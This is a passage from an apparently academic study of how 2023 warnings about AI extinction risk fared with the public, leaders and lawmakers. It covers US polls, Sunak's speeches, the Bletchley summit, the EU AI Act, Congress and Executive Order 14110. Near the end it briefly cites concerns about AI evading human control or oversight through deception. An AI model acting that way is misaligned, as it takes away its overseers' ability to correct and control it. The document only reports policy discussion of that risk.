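Polls of the popular audience in 2023 gave very different results depending on the question. When pollsters asked Americans directly whether AI might endanger humanity, about half or more said that it might, or that the possibility concerned them. But when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, almost nobody mentioned AI. Political scientists call the weight people give an issue its salience, and people can agree with a warning while giving it hardly any weight. Salter's questions about the threat, the solution and new powers are about agreement, but whether people still treat AI as ordinary politics depends more on salience.

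### Could AI end the human race?

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter appeared, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. They had just read another question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have made them more anxious. So between 7 and 11 April, YouGov asked another 1,000 adult citizens without that introduction and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. The share who were concerned about AI was again 46%.

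AI came fifth on that list. Two-thirds of respondents were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, as many were concerned about a world war, and just over half were concerned about a pandemic or climate change. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests that some people will express concern about almost any disaster a pollster mentions. Earlier in the same poll, only 43% had said they were concerned about human extinction in general, compared with the 66% who were then concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. Like the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey, people took the danger more seriously when the question included a cause.

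A poll for Reuters produced a higher figure. Ipsos (2023) interviewed 4,415 adults online between 9 and 15 May and asked whether they agreed that the uncontrollable effects of AI "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind". Some 26% agreed strongly and 35% somewhat, while 22% disagreed and 17% did not know. Reuters' headline, *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), left out "could" and "may". Someone who thought a catastrophe possible but very unlikely could have agreed with the original statement. The poll's other three statements about AI were also critical of the technology or of companies using it, so people who tend to agree with any statement in a poll would have raised the total.

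Both polls came before the extinction statement of 30 May. On 2 and 3 June, the think tank Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 American adults in a survey it funded itself. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It published the results on a forum for the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction from AI, but the survey's invitation did not mention AI.

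Rethink Priorities also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, three times the median among AI researchers, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of respondents said there was no chance. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, which offered verbal options instead of percentages, an estimated 66% had called extinction "not at all likely". AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), an overview of some 28 surveys, concludes that people's real estimate must be far below 15%, because they consistently rank several other dangers above AI. The public had probably not thought about it enough to have a stable estimate.

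People who rejected the statement mostly objected to its urgency. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, they often said that other problems deserved priority or that AI was not yet a threat. Far fewer said that people would keep AI under control (8.8%) or that AI could not cause harm (5%).

### Did the warnings alarm anyone?

Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults on 14 April how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and repeated the question in June. The extinction statement came out between the two surveys. The share who worried "only a little bit" or less fell from 71% to 68%. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Most people were therefore about as calm after a few days of headlines about extinction as they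 had been before.

Over a longer period, concern did rise. Between 31 July and 6 August 2023, Pew Research Center asked 11,201 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) reports that 52% were more concerned and 10% more excited. In December 2022, 38% had been more concerned.

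That increase happened while millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time, so the poll cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the product. Its wording also covers every kind of worry, so a person who feared for their job or privacy would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction. The subject was still new to many people, since only a third had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in December.

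### A pause, and who would enforce it

On the proposed solution, YouGov's poll of 3 April told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months, and asked if they would support one "on some kinds of AI development". Some 69% said yes and 13% said no. In the smaller poll a week later, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of the question:

| What the question included | Support | Oppose |
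|---|---|---|
| No arguments for or against | 57% | 22% |
| The technology leaders' call and their fears, as on 3 April | 61% | 19% |
| The same, with critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

The arguments made little difference. Support for the original wording was eight points lower than on 3 April, perhaps because the letter was no longer news or because the two samples differed.

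A majority of Americans thus gave the pause letter moral support. But a pause on "some kinds" of development is vaguer than what the letter asked for, and YouGov's question didn't specify who would enforce it. AI Impacts cites two polls that found less support. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, 51% supported a pause on AI research after reading messages from both sides. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 49% supported a pause that was "legally enforced". In both polls, 25% were opposed. AI Impacts also reports that most people opposed banning AI altogether, so Yudkowsky's proposed indefinite ban on large training runs would probably have had less support than the six-month pause.

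The answer options in the polls affected the results more than the arguments did. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly. The consultancy Public First also let people choose to continue at around the same pace. In its poll, 39% chose that option and 33% wanted to slow down. AI Impacts warns that Public First and Rethink Priorities may have agendas. The polls still have some value, but a reader who saw only the AI Policy Institute's figures would think the public far more united than it was.

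The public widely supported new government powers in principle. In an Ipsos poll that AI Impacts quotes, 75% thought "unchecked development of AI" was a bigger risk than regulation slowing it down, and 21% thought the opposite. Support for regulation was similar among Democrats and Republicans, so an American politician who wanted to regulate AI had little to fear from voters of either party.

### What people say when nobody mentions AI

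Every month, Gallup asks Americans what they think is "the most important problem facing this country today" and sorts their answers into categories. In 2023 it had no separate category for AI. The closest was "advancement of computers/technology", which less than 0.5% of respondents named in each month from March to September (Gallup, 2023). Respondents could name more than one problem, but almost none named AI.

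Ipsos and Gallup polls from May 2023 covered several of the same subjects, so readers can compare prompted concern in the Ipsos poll with unprompted mentions in Gallup's. The categories do not match exactly. For instance, Ipsos asked about a possible surge of immigration, while Gallup counted any mention of immigration.

| Subject | Very or somewhat concerned when asked (Ipsos) | Named it unprompted as a top problem (Gallup) |
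|---|---|---|
| The 2024 election; elections and democracy | 73% | 1% |
| A government default; federal debt | 69% | 5% |
| AI; computers and technology | 68% | Under 1% |
| Gun violence; guns and gun control | 66% | 5% |
| Immigration | 65% | 13% |

AI looks as pressing as guns or immigration in the Ipsos column. Gallup's figures show how much these subjects differed in importance to people when the pollster didn't name them. Reuters cautioned readers that crime and the economy ranked above AI, but it compared answers to different questions. For example, the 82% it described as worried about a recession had been asked to imagine that the government had defaulted on its debt.

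Gallup's question is a hard test for a warning about extinction because it concerns "this country" and "today", whereas the warnings were about all of humanity and mostly the future. Some people who feared that AI would take their jobs may also have answered "unemployment". Nuclear war does almost as badly on this test. Two-thirds of Americans told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, but the share who named war or fear of war to Gallup that month also rounded to zero.

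Governments nevertheless spend heavily on deterrence and arms control, so a danger can occupy a large part of the state even when the public gives it little thought. De Wilde's fire brigade helps explain why, since people seldom think about a danger when they believe permanent institutions are dealing with it. AI had no such institution in 2023, so people's silence more likely meant that the danger seemed remote or unfamiliar.

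### Agreement that costs nothing

People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI may endanger humankind. Most of these polls did not ask whether they would accept slower medical research, lost business or higher taxes in return for safety, or which other problem should wait. The answers count as moral support in Balzacq's sense, because they make it easier for a government to present a new law as what the public wants. Speakers can use the answers in the same way. After the Reuters poll came out, Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told the agency that his side had the benefit of "public perception that is consistent with the need to take action".

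Such support puts little pressure on a politician who does not want to act. Voters who somewhat agree with a warning but choose a candidate because of inflation or immigration will not punish anyone for ignoring it. Blair went to war in Iraq against majority opinion even though the subject filled the news, and a government has much less to fear from opinions that people rarely think about. Companies that would have to obey an AI law, by contrast, have good reason to follow its progress closely and lobby over the details.

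Weak opinions can still matter when leaders already want to act. In the theory's terms, the popular audience allowed action on AI without demanding it. Because so few people felt strongly, a government could set up a new safety body without much risk of a backlash. It also did not need to keep the public alarmed, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, told people in October 2023 that they need not lose sleep over the risk.

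These polls interviewed only Americans, so they cannot establish what Sunak's own voters thought.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Critics of the 2023 warnings feared a different effect on the public, that talk of extinction would distract people from the harms AI was already causing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, trace this distraction argument to an editorial in *Nature*, to Timnit Gebru and to Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, among others. They set it out in steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

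- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it allows companies to direct public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

If it has these effects, the argument continues, it distracts people from dealing with real harms today.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the growth. ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the warnings. More money might also pay for work on both present and future harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes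 partly from one side of the dispute, but its objections do not depend on that. A critic would still need to show that attention or money moved from present harms to future ones.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether public concern moves in this way. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, harms AI was already causing, or AI's benefits.

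The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more than extinction did. These results contradict the distraction argument as a claim about what ordinary people care about.

The experiments do not rule out other versions of the argument. The critics' claim is about how much attention each risk gets, while ratings of concern are closer to a measure of whether people agree that a risk is serious. A survey respondent can call every risk serious, but a legislature has limited time for hearings and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The concerns raised by Kaltheuner and the *Nature* editorial were mainly about companies, politicians and regulators, and an experiment on the public cannot show how those groups divide their time. Reading a few headlines is also much less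 exposure than months of news coverage.

### From 2023 to late 2026

Concern about AI was high and apparently still growing in the autumn of 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a poll released a week later by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). By the end of October, more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

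Public belief in the threat has probably grown since 2023, but these polls cannot establish by how much. The 46% in YouGov's 2023 poll and the 73% in Quinnipiac's are not directly comparable, because YouGov asked about the end of the human race and Quinnipiac about a threat to survival. Results can also vary when the wording stays the same: YouGov's two polls on the pause, taken a week apart, differed by eight points.

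Gallup has kept its question the same, and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem has barely changed. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, it was 1% in August and September 2026, which is about a dozen people in a sample of 1,200, the size of the July sample (Gallup, 2026). The share had already reached 1% in March and April 2024 and then fallen back (Gallup, 2024). In September 2026, 30% of Americans named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Three and a half years after the pause letter, agreement had changed more than salience, at least by this demanding measure.

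The partisan gap in concern about AI has also reversed and looks much wider, though the polls asked different questions. In May 2023, 67% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats told Ipsos that AI might risk the future of humankind. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. One possible reason is that a Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican in 2026, and people may trust a powerful technology less when the other party is in charge of it. If so, part of the new concern is ordinary party politics, and it would count as such under Salter's first question.

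Fear of extinction does not seem to be the main reason for the growth. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's poll that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others" than about AI itself threatening humans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The scientists at Ditchley Park had asked for something close to the second aim. But a person may want human control because of a faulty medical system or an autonomous weapon, without thinking about extinction.

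People have also come to object to the effects of running AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had grown more concerned over the previous year about AI's environmental impact, and data centres became an issue in the 2026 elections. Data centres are much easier to present as a threat than human extinction because people can see them from the road and, if they raise the price of electricity, see the increase on their monthly bills.

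## What did political leaders and lawmakers accept?

Because the public allowed action on AI without demanding it, politicians could largely decide for themselves how to answer the warnings. Leaders in Britain and the European Union repeated the extinction statement in speeches, and American senators held a hearing and a series of private forums on AI. The politicians disagreed much more about the remedy than about the threat. Of the three, only the European Union made binding rules for the most powerful models, in a law it had begun writing two years before the warnings.

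### Sunak's two messages

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak discussed the risks of AI with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), describes these risks as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The meeting took place six days before the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, the year's best-known warning about AI, which all three executives signed.

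The proposed remedies were mild. Sunak and the executives discussed voluntary actions by the laboratories, and the executives agreed to work with a new government taskforce that had £100 million in initial funding. Sunak also defended his government's March White Paper, which left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law.

Less than three weeks later, Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he began by describing a "moment of huge opportunity" and said Britain needed to act quickly if it wanted to remain one of the world's technology capitals. Later in the speech, he said he also wanted the country to be the home of global AI safety regulation.

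Rishi Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger at the Royal Society on 26 October, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He warned that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the "most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of it completely. He then read out the extinction statement, but immediately added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said leaders still had a responsibility to act because, if it did happen, the consequences would be "incredibly serious".

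The two messages are consistent, since a disaster can be both unlikely and terrible. They also suited different listeners. Sunak promised the public "peace of mind" and told the technology industry that he would always lean towards encouraging innovation. He also gave other governments a reason to attend the following week's summit, to which he had invited them. Salter would expect a speaker to adjust a claim for each of these audiences, but Salter had mainly separate settings in mind, whereas Sunak had to address all of them in one televised speech.

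Sunak also adjusted the claim in an unusual direction, by emphasising its uncertainty when he spoke to the public. In Salter's Iraq example, the uncertainty was removed before the claim reached the public. One explanation is that the leaders who wanted to invade Iraq needed support for a war, whereas Sunak wasn't asking voters for anything, and frightened voters might have demanded the regulation he hoped to avoid. He may also have believed that extinction was unlikely.

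Journalists chose between the messages. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) led with the danger of extinction and attributed the warning to Sunak, although he had been quoting the experts. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* began with the message that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over. LBC's readers could have thought that the prime minister had endorsed the extinction statement, while Computer Weekly's could have thought that he had played it down.

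### Accepting the danger without a law

Sunak responded more clearly to the proposed remedies, saying that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." His reasons were that his government believed in innovation and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed a global panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments.

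Some of Sunak's own arguments pointed towards stronger measures. He said that competition gave companies a reason to build the best models as fast as possible, so governments should not let them mark "their own homework". But he also said that Britain could examine the models because the companies had trusted it with privileged access. A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, which would end the testing. The best defence of testing first and legislating later is that a government can start testing within months, and the results would help it write a better law.

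Sunak accepted that extinction was possible, but not that it was imminent. He rejected a pause and new legislation, and chose research and testing instead. His government continued to treat AI mainly as a source of growth, and in the same speech he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer that businesses as well as researchers could use.

The laboratory heads had warned him in May, and by October he was passing the warning on to other governments. This change of role is a clear case of what Wertman and Kaunert call "positional duality".

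### What countries signed at Bletchley

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

The governments that signed the UK summit's declaration accepted that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and said that control problems could arise when a system's aims did not match what people intended. But the words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the declaration, so a government could sign it while believing that the worst AI could do was help terrorists start an epidemic.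 In *On the UK Summit*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong complained that the declaration "neglected existential risk" but still called the summit a success, partly because two more would follow.

The signatories took on no binding duties. They resolved to cooperate and to support a network of safety researchers, and they encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. They expected each country to make its own policies and noted that these might differ. They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation" regulation.

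Comparing the requests in the warnings, including those of the scientists at Ditchley Park, with the results shows how much governments left out.

| What the warnings asked for | What came out of the summit |
|---|---|
| A pause in training the most powerful systems | No agreement, though one roundtable raised the possibility |
| Registration of powerful models | No agreement |
| Independent audits | No legal duty; ten countries and the EU planned to build up public testing, and companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models |
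| Red lines that would force a shutdown | No agreement |
| Proof of safety from developers | Left for later summits |
| More safety research | Support for a research network and an international scientific report |

The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes several stronger measures that participants put off until the next summits, in South Korea and France. Several participants thought that governments would eventually have to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that governments might presume some models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, or test models during training. So politicians and officials knew about these options when they agreed to weaker measures.

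The agreement on testing was also cautious. According to the UK government's record, the participating governments had a "responsibility for the overall framework for AI in their countries", but their investment in testing would depend on their circumstances. Sunak described the results more grandly, saying they would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Ana Valdivia, a lecturer in AI policy, pointed to the lack of legislation. She thought the discussions strongly supported regulation in Britain, while Sunak still considered it premature.

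### Existential for whom?

Participants were more candid in the roundtables than in the declaration. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries, which Britain published without adopting as its own policy. The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister for communications, Josephine Teo, concluded that "current models do not present an existential risk" and that it was unclear whether anyone could build a system that would escape human control. It also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. Its members thought that governments might need to impose near-term restrictions on some development "or potentially even a pause".

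*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the sentence about current models as a calmer view after a year of dire warnings. That is fair for the models of 2023, but the signatories of the extinction statement had been worried about later models, and the roundtable reached no conclusion about those.

Members of another roundtable applied the same word to the risks of known AI systems, which they described as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made a similar argument in a speech at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit. She described an older man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

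In the theory's terms, Harris was proposing another referent object. The extinction statement concerned humanity's survival, while she asked her listeners to consider what one person needs to survive. This let her take the summit's subject seriously while shifting attention to the harms that Timnit Gebru and other critics wanted governments to address. Her example also called for a different remedy, since testing a new model for dangerous capabilities would not restore a person's insurance.

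Many of the people who shared her concern did not attend the summit. CSIS reports that most civil society organisations in London for the event met separately at the British Library because they were not on the guest list. The British government had made the rules of this setting by choosing whom to invite and limiting the agenda to the most advanced models.

The narrow agenda probably made it easier for the United States and China to agree. According to CSIS, the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to cover only criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups, although many American officials worried about attacks by China. Sears argued that great powers must treat a danger as a threat to humanity before they can control it. At Bletchley, the United States and China agreed on a description of the danger, but neither accepted a limit on its own laboratories.

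### Von der Leyen and a bill already under way

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement six weeks before Sunak did. In the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, delivered to the European Parliament on 13 September, she introduced it as a warning from hundreds of leading developers and experts. She said, with the urgency of a securitizing move, that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected and that there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

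But she followed it with ordinary legislative business. She asked the Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The Commission had proposed the bill in April 2021. She also called for an international scientific panel, like the one Sunak later proposed. Then, rather than endorse a pause, she announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to start-ups so that more European companies could train their own AI models.

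Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a critical review of research on existential risk from AI, treat the speech as evidence that the story of catastrophic AI was already "materializing in policy decisions". The speech shows that the warning had reached the head of the Commission and that she found it useful. It is weaker evidence of a policy decision, because the main measure she offered was more than two years old. Mangin noted in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative to open up EU high-performance* that the Commission, the Parliament and the member states were already negotiating its final text and would next meet on 2 October.

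### The fight over general-purpose models

The original bill regulated AI according to its use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would face strict rules, for example, while the maker of a spam filter would face almost none. This worked badly for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which a customer can use for either task. The member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the bill in December 2022. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to impose duties on the developers of all foundation models, which are large models that other companies adapt to many uses.

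In the autumn, negotiators moved towards stricter rules for only the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy objected. Euractiv (2023) obtained their joint paper in November and reported that they wanted codes of conduct for foundation models, at first without sanctions. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", which did not make clear what would happen to a company that broke the code. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, the governments would have required developers to publish technical information about their models, their intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would have had a European body draw up guidelines.

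The three governments had commercial reasons to object. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building foundation models and opposed strict rules, and the French and German governments hoped that European companies would catch up with American ones. But the paper also argued, as quoted by TechInformed, that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

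Less than three weeks earlier, all three governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which attributed potentially catastrophic harm to the capabilities of the models. Regulators have a reason to examine a model before anyone uses it if the danger comes from what the model can do, but they can leave it alone if the danger comes only from how it is applied. Accepting at Bletchley that the danger lay in capabilities created no legal duties, whereas accepting it in Brussels would have created them for the three governments' own companies. Their paper amounted to an attempt at desecuritization, because it described general-purpose AI as an ordinary product that becomes risky in certain uses.

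They did not get their way in the political agreement that negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached on 8 December, after three days of talks. Under the agreement, all developers of general-purpose models would have to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they found, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

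The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that can create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is ten trillion trillion single calculations, such as multiplications. Outside estimates put GPT-4 slightly above this threshold. Regulators chose computation as the measure because a developer can calculate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is an approximate measure of danger, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. The Commission can therefore designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose a systemic risk.

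France, Germany and Italy did get codes included in the EU's AI Act. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they are meeting their obligations, but the obligations are law, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* describes the outcome as enforceable rules with penalties. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

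### Did the warning or the bill produce the rules?

Europe could act so quickly because the Commission had written the bill long before the warnings, and the negotiators wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was already open. In Britain, by contrast, Sunak repeated the same warning but had no bill to which he could attach a remedy, and he did not want one.

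The special rules for the most powerful models were not in the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so they need another explanation. ChatGPT is an obvious cause, since it showed legislators what the original draft had missed. The warnings also had some effect. In April 2023, leading members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied publicly to the pause letter. They rejected its more alarmist statements but agreed that very powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules for it in the Act. Parliamentary committees approved such rules on 11 May, before the extinction statement was published, so that statement cannot have caused them.

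The wording of the law also shows a trace of the warnings. In a recital, which explains a law's purpose without imposing duties, legislators listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the systemic risks. The same phrase appears in the Bletchley Declaration. European legislators thus adopted a concern about losing control of AI from an international discussion that the warnings helped to start.

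But the separate category for powerful models was also attractive because it placed the heaviest duties on a few companies, most of them American, and spared smaller European ones. A government that cared only about Mistral's costs could accept it. The Act also defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights, so a legislator could vote for it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Most likely, the bill made a law possible, ChatGPT led lawmakers to add general-purpose models to it, and the warnings strengthened the case for treating the most capable models separately.

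### Congress listens

The US Congress had no comparable bill under negotiation when Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The evening before, he had demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 members of the House at a private dinner. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording in which software imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT. He used it to show how easily someone could fake his support for Russia's war in Ukraine.

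Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Many senators likewise saw AI as another problem with large technology companies, and they asked mostly about elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and local news. Senator Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atomic bomb. But apart from John Kennedy's question about a plot to kill everyone, senators spent little time on extinction. Judged by Salter's first question, they were treating AI as ordinary politics.

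Some lawmakers accepted Altman's solution anyway. In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, a Democrat and a Republican, published an outline for a law that would create an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models. This was the closest members of Congress came to formally supporting Altman's request, but two senators cannot authorise anything on their own, and the outline never became law.

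Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, started a separate process. Between September and December, he and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, private meetings where senators heard from executives, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates. More than 60 senators attended the first, along with Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Schumer told reporters that he had asked the guests whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that all of them had raised a hand.

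That show of hands settled little, because a guest who wanted a licensing agency and one who wanted a few voluntary standards could both raise their hands. Hawley stayed away and criticised Schumer for inviting the heads of the largest companies to advise senators behind closed doors. The format also makes it hard for a researcher to learn what senators accepted, since the senators could not question the guests freely and left no public record of a debate.

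The eighth of Schumer's nine forums covered "doomsday scenarios", so the extinction warning was discussed. The other eight were about subjects such as innovation, work, elections, copyright and national security. When Schumer and his colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024, their most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year in government spending on non-defence AI research. They left most of the legislation to Senate committees.

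The Congress that heard Altman testify ended in January 2025 without passing a law to license, pause or require testing of powerful models. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, but only Congress could create the agency Altman wanted, and it did not give that formal support.

Congress never voted against a licensing agency, so its inaction is weaker evidence of disagreement than a defeat would have been. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, which made any major law difficult to pass. Several committees could claim jurisdiction over AI, and many members feared that strict rules would help China. Voters also did not press members to act.

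### What gets a legislator's attention?

Politicians rarely explain which kind of argument persuaded them. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, studied the question with an experiment in late 2021. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff 2023).

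The researchers randomly assigned each office one of six messages. The messages contained a story, expert information or, for comparison, only background on the think tank. Each message also emphasised either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. They then recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

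Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison message, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. The ethical and economic messages also did equally well. They add that this was true regardless of party (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI responded more, as did legislatures with more staff and resources.

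The experiment has a large and varied sample, and because it assigned the messages at random, they probably caused the differences. But it tested interest in AI policy in general, a year before ChatGPT, and none of the messages claimed that AI could cause extinction. A click shows only that someone in the office, perhaps an assistant, wanted to know more. It does not show whether lawmakers accepted a threat, a solution or new powers, which is what Salter asks about.

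The results are still relevant to the competing warnings of 2023. The extinction statement relied on its signatories' authority and told no story, while Harris told a story about an ordinary man who lost his insurance. If legislators respond to both approaches, a famous list of experts has no automatic advantage. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, finds that AI's economic, geopolitical and ethical implications were especially prominent frames in American policy debates, so anyone who wanted to talk about extinction had to compete with all three.

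In August 2024, both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill inspired by concern about catastrophic risk that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. It would have required safety testing of the largest models and made their developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument in 2023. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

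## What did officials turn the warnings into?

Congress passed no AI law in response to the warnings, but President Joe Biden gave existing agencies new work through Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The British government had no AI bill either, but it had been hiring researchers into one of its departments since the summer.

Officials in both countries could do little with the warning that AI might cause human extinction, because an agency needs to know which companies to write to, what to ask them and which dangers to look for.

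### From extinction to a reporting form

In the United States, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a class of "dual-use foundation models". Such a model is trained on broad data, works in many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

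The drafters gave three examples of these tasks:

- helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically in order to attack many targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last of these is the part of the definition closest to the warnings. Bengio and the other scientists at Ditchley Park had feared that systems would escape human control and that this might end in catastrophe. The drafters included the loss of control but didn't mention catastrophe. That makes sense for an agency, because testers can check whether a model deceives them but cannot test for the end of humanity.

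Companies could not tell in advance from this definition whether the rules applied to them, so the drafters added a threshold for computing power, as European legislators did a few weeks later. Until the Commerce Department worked out a better test, the rules would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

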